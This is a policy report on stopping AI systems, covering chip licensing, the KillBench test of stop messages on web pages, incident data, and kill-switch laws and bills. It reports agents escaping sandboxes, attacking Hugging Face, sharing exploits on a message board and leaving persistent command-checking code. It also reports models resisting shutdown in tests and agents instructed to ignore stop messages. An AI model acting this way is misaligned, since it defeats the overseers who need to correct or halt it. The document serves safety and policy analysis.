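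Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each doing a simple job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data.

1. When the chip is switched on, every block has an allowance of zero and refuses to work.
2. Each block generates a random number and sends it to the authority that grants licences, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number. An old licence will not work again, because the block generates a new number each time.
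4. The block checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working.

The allowance limits computing work instead of time, so an attacker can't get more computation by slowing the chip's clock. But a chip that runs at half speed will take twice as long to use up its allowance.

Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. But a fault in one block could spoil the chip's calculations. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would develop such a fault.

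The signing keys are another risk. A thief could use them to license any chip, and destroying every copy would stop all the chips permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign. Licences would last for days so that a network failure did not halt legitimate work. But a stolen model could also run for days after the authority refused a new licence, which makes licensing a slow fallback.

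Simpler versions may be possible sooner. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) estimated that some existing chips could support licensing through their built-in software within a year. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that slow down instead of stopping when a licence runs out. Some commercial hardware already uses operating licences, but the US think tank CNAS (2024) warned that these are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip.

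Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objects that such controls could make American chips more expensive and less competitive. Users at home and abroad might also fear that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computers. Shared control of the keys would ease that fear only if users trusted the other key holders.

### Asking an agent to stop

A website under attack by somebody else's agent can put text on its pages that tells the agent to stop, but it cannot revoke the agent's credentials or shut down its model. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) built a benchmark, KillBench, to test whether such text works.

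The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 prompts for harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data or looking for security flaws. They put a stop message on the second page each agent visited and counted how many agents halted immediately, before doing anything harmful. They left out agents that refused the task before seeing the message. The models included Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2 and three open models, one of which had its safety training removed. The researchers also gave 250 harmless tasks to agents running on GPT-5.2, to find out whether the messages would stop legitimate work.

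| Message on the page | Harmful agents that halted, on average | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, a message chosen by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| A direct command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters optimised by computer | 3.7% | 48.4% |

AutoGuard had the best result, 98%, against an agent that used Grok-4.3 and could read images. But AutoGuard's average fell to 16.4% when an agent had instructions to ignore stop messages. The legal warning stopped almost none of the agents whose model had lost its safety training.

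Even AutoGuard failed more than half the time on average, whereas a safety function at the lowest of the four safety integrity levels may fail on at most one demand in ten. The message is also a poor independent channel, because it works only if the agent reads and obeys it.

The method would probably work less well on real websites, where an agent might never open the page with the message. In the test, every agent that got that far received it. The researchers ran each combination once and tested only web-browsing agents. Their current results predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may respond differently. A website could limit the harm to legitimate users by placing the message only on sensitive pages, such as account settings and payments.

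### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez found that nobody stopped the AI in about 80% of 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. The analysis started with 1,400 incidents and left out 187 in which AI was not central to the harm. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents. Perez set the rules for settling their disagreements and decided some hard cases personally.

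In 972 of the remaining incidents, nothing interrupted the system while it was causing harm. A later withdrawal did not count as a stop. In the other 241, the most common reason for the stop was a company's own decision (76 incidents). Built-in technical stops accounted for only 32.

Perez found that in 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop would have been possible but the necessary technology or authority was missing. In the other 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. The database also favours harms that became public, so it may omit cases where a stop quietly prevented harm. For these reasons, the figures do not mean that AI stop mechanisms fail 80% of the time.

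The classification is uncertain too. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Even when the models agree, both can be making the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or important, and changed the classification of five.

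Perez found that autonomous systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop, but only six of the 30 autonomous systems with such a gap were software agents. Fifteen were vehicles and eight were robots. The data therefore provide little evidence about how well modern AI agents can be stopped.

### Where the comparison with machines fails

A developer cannot recall a model with open weights the way a manufacturer recalls a dangerous machine, because anyone can download and keep a copy. In the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting risks as irreversible and note that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. They estimate that the best open models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. If a company withdraws a closed model because of what it can do, an open model may have the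 same ability within a year.

Copies of a model share weaknesses, as copies of any program do, but agents can also pass on what they discover. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents independently took control of the machines running their sandboxes. Others learned methods from the message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to an independent investigation that Perez cites. Once one agent finds a flaw, many others can quickly use it to get around their controls. Investigators must also remove what the agents leave behind, because a later model may find it, as happened with the stolen signing key.

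In tests, some models have also acted against attempts to shut them down, as Fortune's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026) reported. The formulas for random faults do not cover this behavior. An engineer can estimate a valve's reliability from past failures because valves do not fail deliberately. If an agent might search for gaps in its controls, the designer should assume that it will find some, as security engineers do with human attackers.

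### Can outside controls be enough?

The case for relying on outside controls is strongest for hosted models, because a model cannot take another step if its provider refuses to run it, whatever it has learned and whatever its goals. Lee and colleagues describe such interventions as reliable, and Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 cut off users around the world in one evening. The provider's customers can also use credentials and gateways to stop an agent without the model's help.

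Others argue that no single switch can stop an agent that has spread. Axios reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull". Perez argues that stopping an agent in one place may leave its activity running elsewhere. OpenAI's agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Shutting down the model would have stopped the agents from making new decisions, but the program would have kept checking until somebody removed it.

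The disagreement depends largely on whether an agent can run its model on machines the provider does not control. OpenAI's agents ran code on other companies' servers, but OpenAI's account contains no indication that they copied the weights, so OpenAI could still shut down the models. If the agents had copied the weights and found enough computing power, OpenAI would have had to rely on other companies to find and disconnect them. Chip licences might help in that case, but they are still mostly a proposal.

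Outside controls can therefore be enough for a hosted model, provided they also keep the weights from being copied out before a stop can work. If the weights take up one terabyte, a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in about 13 minutes, less than half the time OpenAI gives its staff to judge an alarm. If a gateway let only ten gigabytes leave each day, the same copy would take 100 days.

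## What does the law require of those who run AI systems?

A company that hosts an AI model can usually cut it off, but few laws require companies to have that ability. Perez examined forty laws, standards and corporate policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system that is already running.

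### The EU's stop button

The EU AI Act's stop requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must let a human overseer interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state", but the Act does not define "safe state".

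Article 26(5) covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If a deployer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as the provider instructs, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

Both duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. An agent that only pays refunds would probably not count as high-risk, so the online shop would not need a stop button for it.

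The duty can also move to a company that cannot carry it out. If the shop buys a hiring agent and puts its own name on it, the shop becomes the provider and must supply the stop mechanism, even though the original developer may still run the model. The developer owes the shop information and "reasonably expected technical access", but Perez points out that the Act requires this help mainly for showing that the system meets the rules, not for stopping it.

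No public authority can order anyone to use the stop button described in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. National authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn or recalled, and a recall can include disabling it. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work slowly. A provider generally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if somebody has died.

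### South Korea, Vietnam and China

Since 2020, Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has allowed the head of any central government agency to require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". They must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a function it has not built. The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how the function might work.

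Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns the responsibilities more completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension.

China's rules mainly control information. A 2023 measure requires generative AI providers to stop producing illegal content and lets regulators suspend their services. A 2026 measure on human-like chatbots requires a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records.

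### The United States and Britain

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models was an export control. Executive Order 14409, issued the same month, only sets up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to new models.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives that authority any power to interrupt the model. The current version of the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

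California law requires a stop in one case, which concerns labelling. If a customer modifies a licensed AI system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, though the system keeps running for everyone else. Twelve states have also passed laws requiring operators of companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but none of these laws requires the chatbot to end the conversation.

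The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez, so no AI-specific law there required a stop.

### What the forty instruments leave out

Perez's survey left out laws that govern older activities, such as driving and trading, in which AI is now used. Texas, for example, must suspend or restrict the authorisation of a driverless vehicle that is unsafe to operate, and financial rules already require a kill switch for AI programs that trade on EU markets. The survey therefore understates how much power there is to stop AI systems in regulated industries. It is more accurate for general-purpose agents, which often fall outside those industries.

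Even the seven binding instruments leave three large gaps. One is that an agent may run on one company's servers and use another company's model, but no instrument requires the companies to coordinate to stop it. The EU Act specifies who must inform whom, but not who must act first, and nobody has to confirm that the system has halted. Voluntary cooperation has limits. When security companies and internet registries worked together against the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

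Of the seven instruments, only China's chatbot rule requires a company to keep records when it stops a service. No instrument specifies who may restart a system or what they must show first. Anthropic's models returned in stages in June and July 2026 because the company and the government worked out the steps between themselves.

Company policies do not fill these gaps. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published commitments to delay or halt the development or release of a dangerous model, but Perez found nothing in them about stopping one that is already running. Microsoft's 2022 standard asks its teams to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint. This comes close to requiring a stop time, but the standard sets no maximum.

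### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In early October it was still with a subcommittee.

| Question | What the bill's text provides |
|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Companies that offer an AI system to others, for example as a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power |
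| What must they be able to do? | Stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down |
| What triggers a government order? | Interference with a lawful shutdown; unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage; concealment from monitoring or shutdown controls; loss of control |
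| Who gives the order? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Can the company appeal? | Yes, within 48 hours to the Secretary and within 60 days to a federal appeals court, but an appeal to the Secretary does not suspend the order |
| What are the fines? | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaking the emergency-order provisions |

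Summaries of the bill differ from its text. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the larger fine as $20 million per violation rather than per day, as in the text. A summary from the Office of Congressman Lieu lists the ability to throttle a system as a requirement. Under the text, the Secretary only has to consider requiring it, along with other graded measures such as disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

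Even the larger fine might not be enough to make a company obey an order to shut down a model. At $20 million a day, the fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from the model could lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

The bill might not have covered OpenAI's July incident. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. But one of the models was an internal research model, and the bill may not cover models that earn no revenue. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the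 attack, which may explain the gap.

### Other proposals

On 16 September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul objected that such a broad rule could cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. Paul's objection was enough to block the bill.

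Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that none of three Senate AI proposals had a timetable for a vote. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described another draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

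Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill 5417, a bill from Representative Tom Kean, and California's executive order N-9-26 among the recent kill-switch proposals. Governor Gavin Newsom issued the order on 18 September to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. A governor's order directs state agencies, so imposing a general duty on private developers would normally require a new law.

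Newsom had vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative they controlled, and to state in advance when they would do so. Another California bill that did not become law, the PAUSE Act, would have required a companion chatbot to automatically stop replying if a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours. The chatbot could not have resumed until a human moderator had reviewed the messages and decided what to do next.

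### How do the rules compare with engineering practice?

| What engineers would specify | EU AI Act, Articles 14(4)(e) and 26(5) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum stop time | None | None, but the company must confirm the stop "as soon as practicable" |
| Regular test | None | None, but officials must verify compliance after an order |
| Independent stop channel | None | None |
| Safe state | Required but not defined | Not mentioned, though the Secretary must consider backup systems |
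| Evidence to keep | None | Model weights and telemetry (operating data) |
| Restart rule | None | None |

Under an introductory passage in the EU Act, an AI system should have built-in limits that it cannot override. This is close to a requirement for independence, but such passages are not binding by themselves.

Legislators can reasonably leave technical details to standards bodies, as they do for the emergency stop button on a factory machine. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security issue binding rules within 90 days and voluntary standards within 180 days. The binding rules could include a time limit for stopping and a test, but officials would have to write those rules before the standards were due.

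Hidden faults are a more serious problem. Under the bill, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is fair to a company that tests its kill switch every month and repairs what it finds. But a company that never tests its switch may not discover a defect until an emergency, and could still escape a fine by repairing it within 30 days. Requiring companies to test their switches and record the results would close this gap.

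### Who should hold the power to stop?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

Kennedy would leave the decision to the company, which knows the system best and can act within minutes. But the company loses money while the system is off, and it controls most of the evidence about whether a stop is necessary. Perez notes that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google design the tests, interpret the results and decide how much outsiders can examine. Under the EU Act, even a deployer that suspects a danger has to judge it against the provider's instructions.

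A regulator does not lose sales when a model goes offline, but it may act on weak evidence or for political reasons. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June, it cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

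It may also be unclear which official is responsible. Executive Order 14409 gives AI security tasks to five senior officials without naming a lead. South Korea lets any agency head order a shutdown, which makes both needed and mistaken orders more likely.

Courts are more independent and can hear both sides. They ordered 41 of the stops in Perez's incident data. But an agent can cause harm long before a hearing, and judges may let a disputed system keep running. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, let judges keep using the reoffending-prediction program COMPAS at sentencing, subject only to cautionary limits.

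The company, a regulator and a court can share the power to stop an AI system. The company can stop its system at any time, the regulator can order a stop if the company does not act, and the court can review the order afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act follows roughly this pattern. Perez would add that a government order should expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary, and that it should state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they are met.

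An expiry date limits abuse, but it conflicts with the engineering rule that a stop lasts until somebody deliberately resets it. If officials missed the renewal deadline, the company could restart a model that still had the original fault. The law could instead keep the model off until the named person certifies that it is safe, but a hostile government could then choose someone who would never agree. To guard against that, the company would need the right to ask a court for permission to restart, with a deadline for the court's decision.
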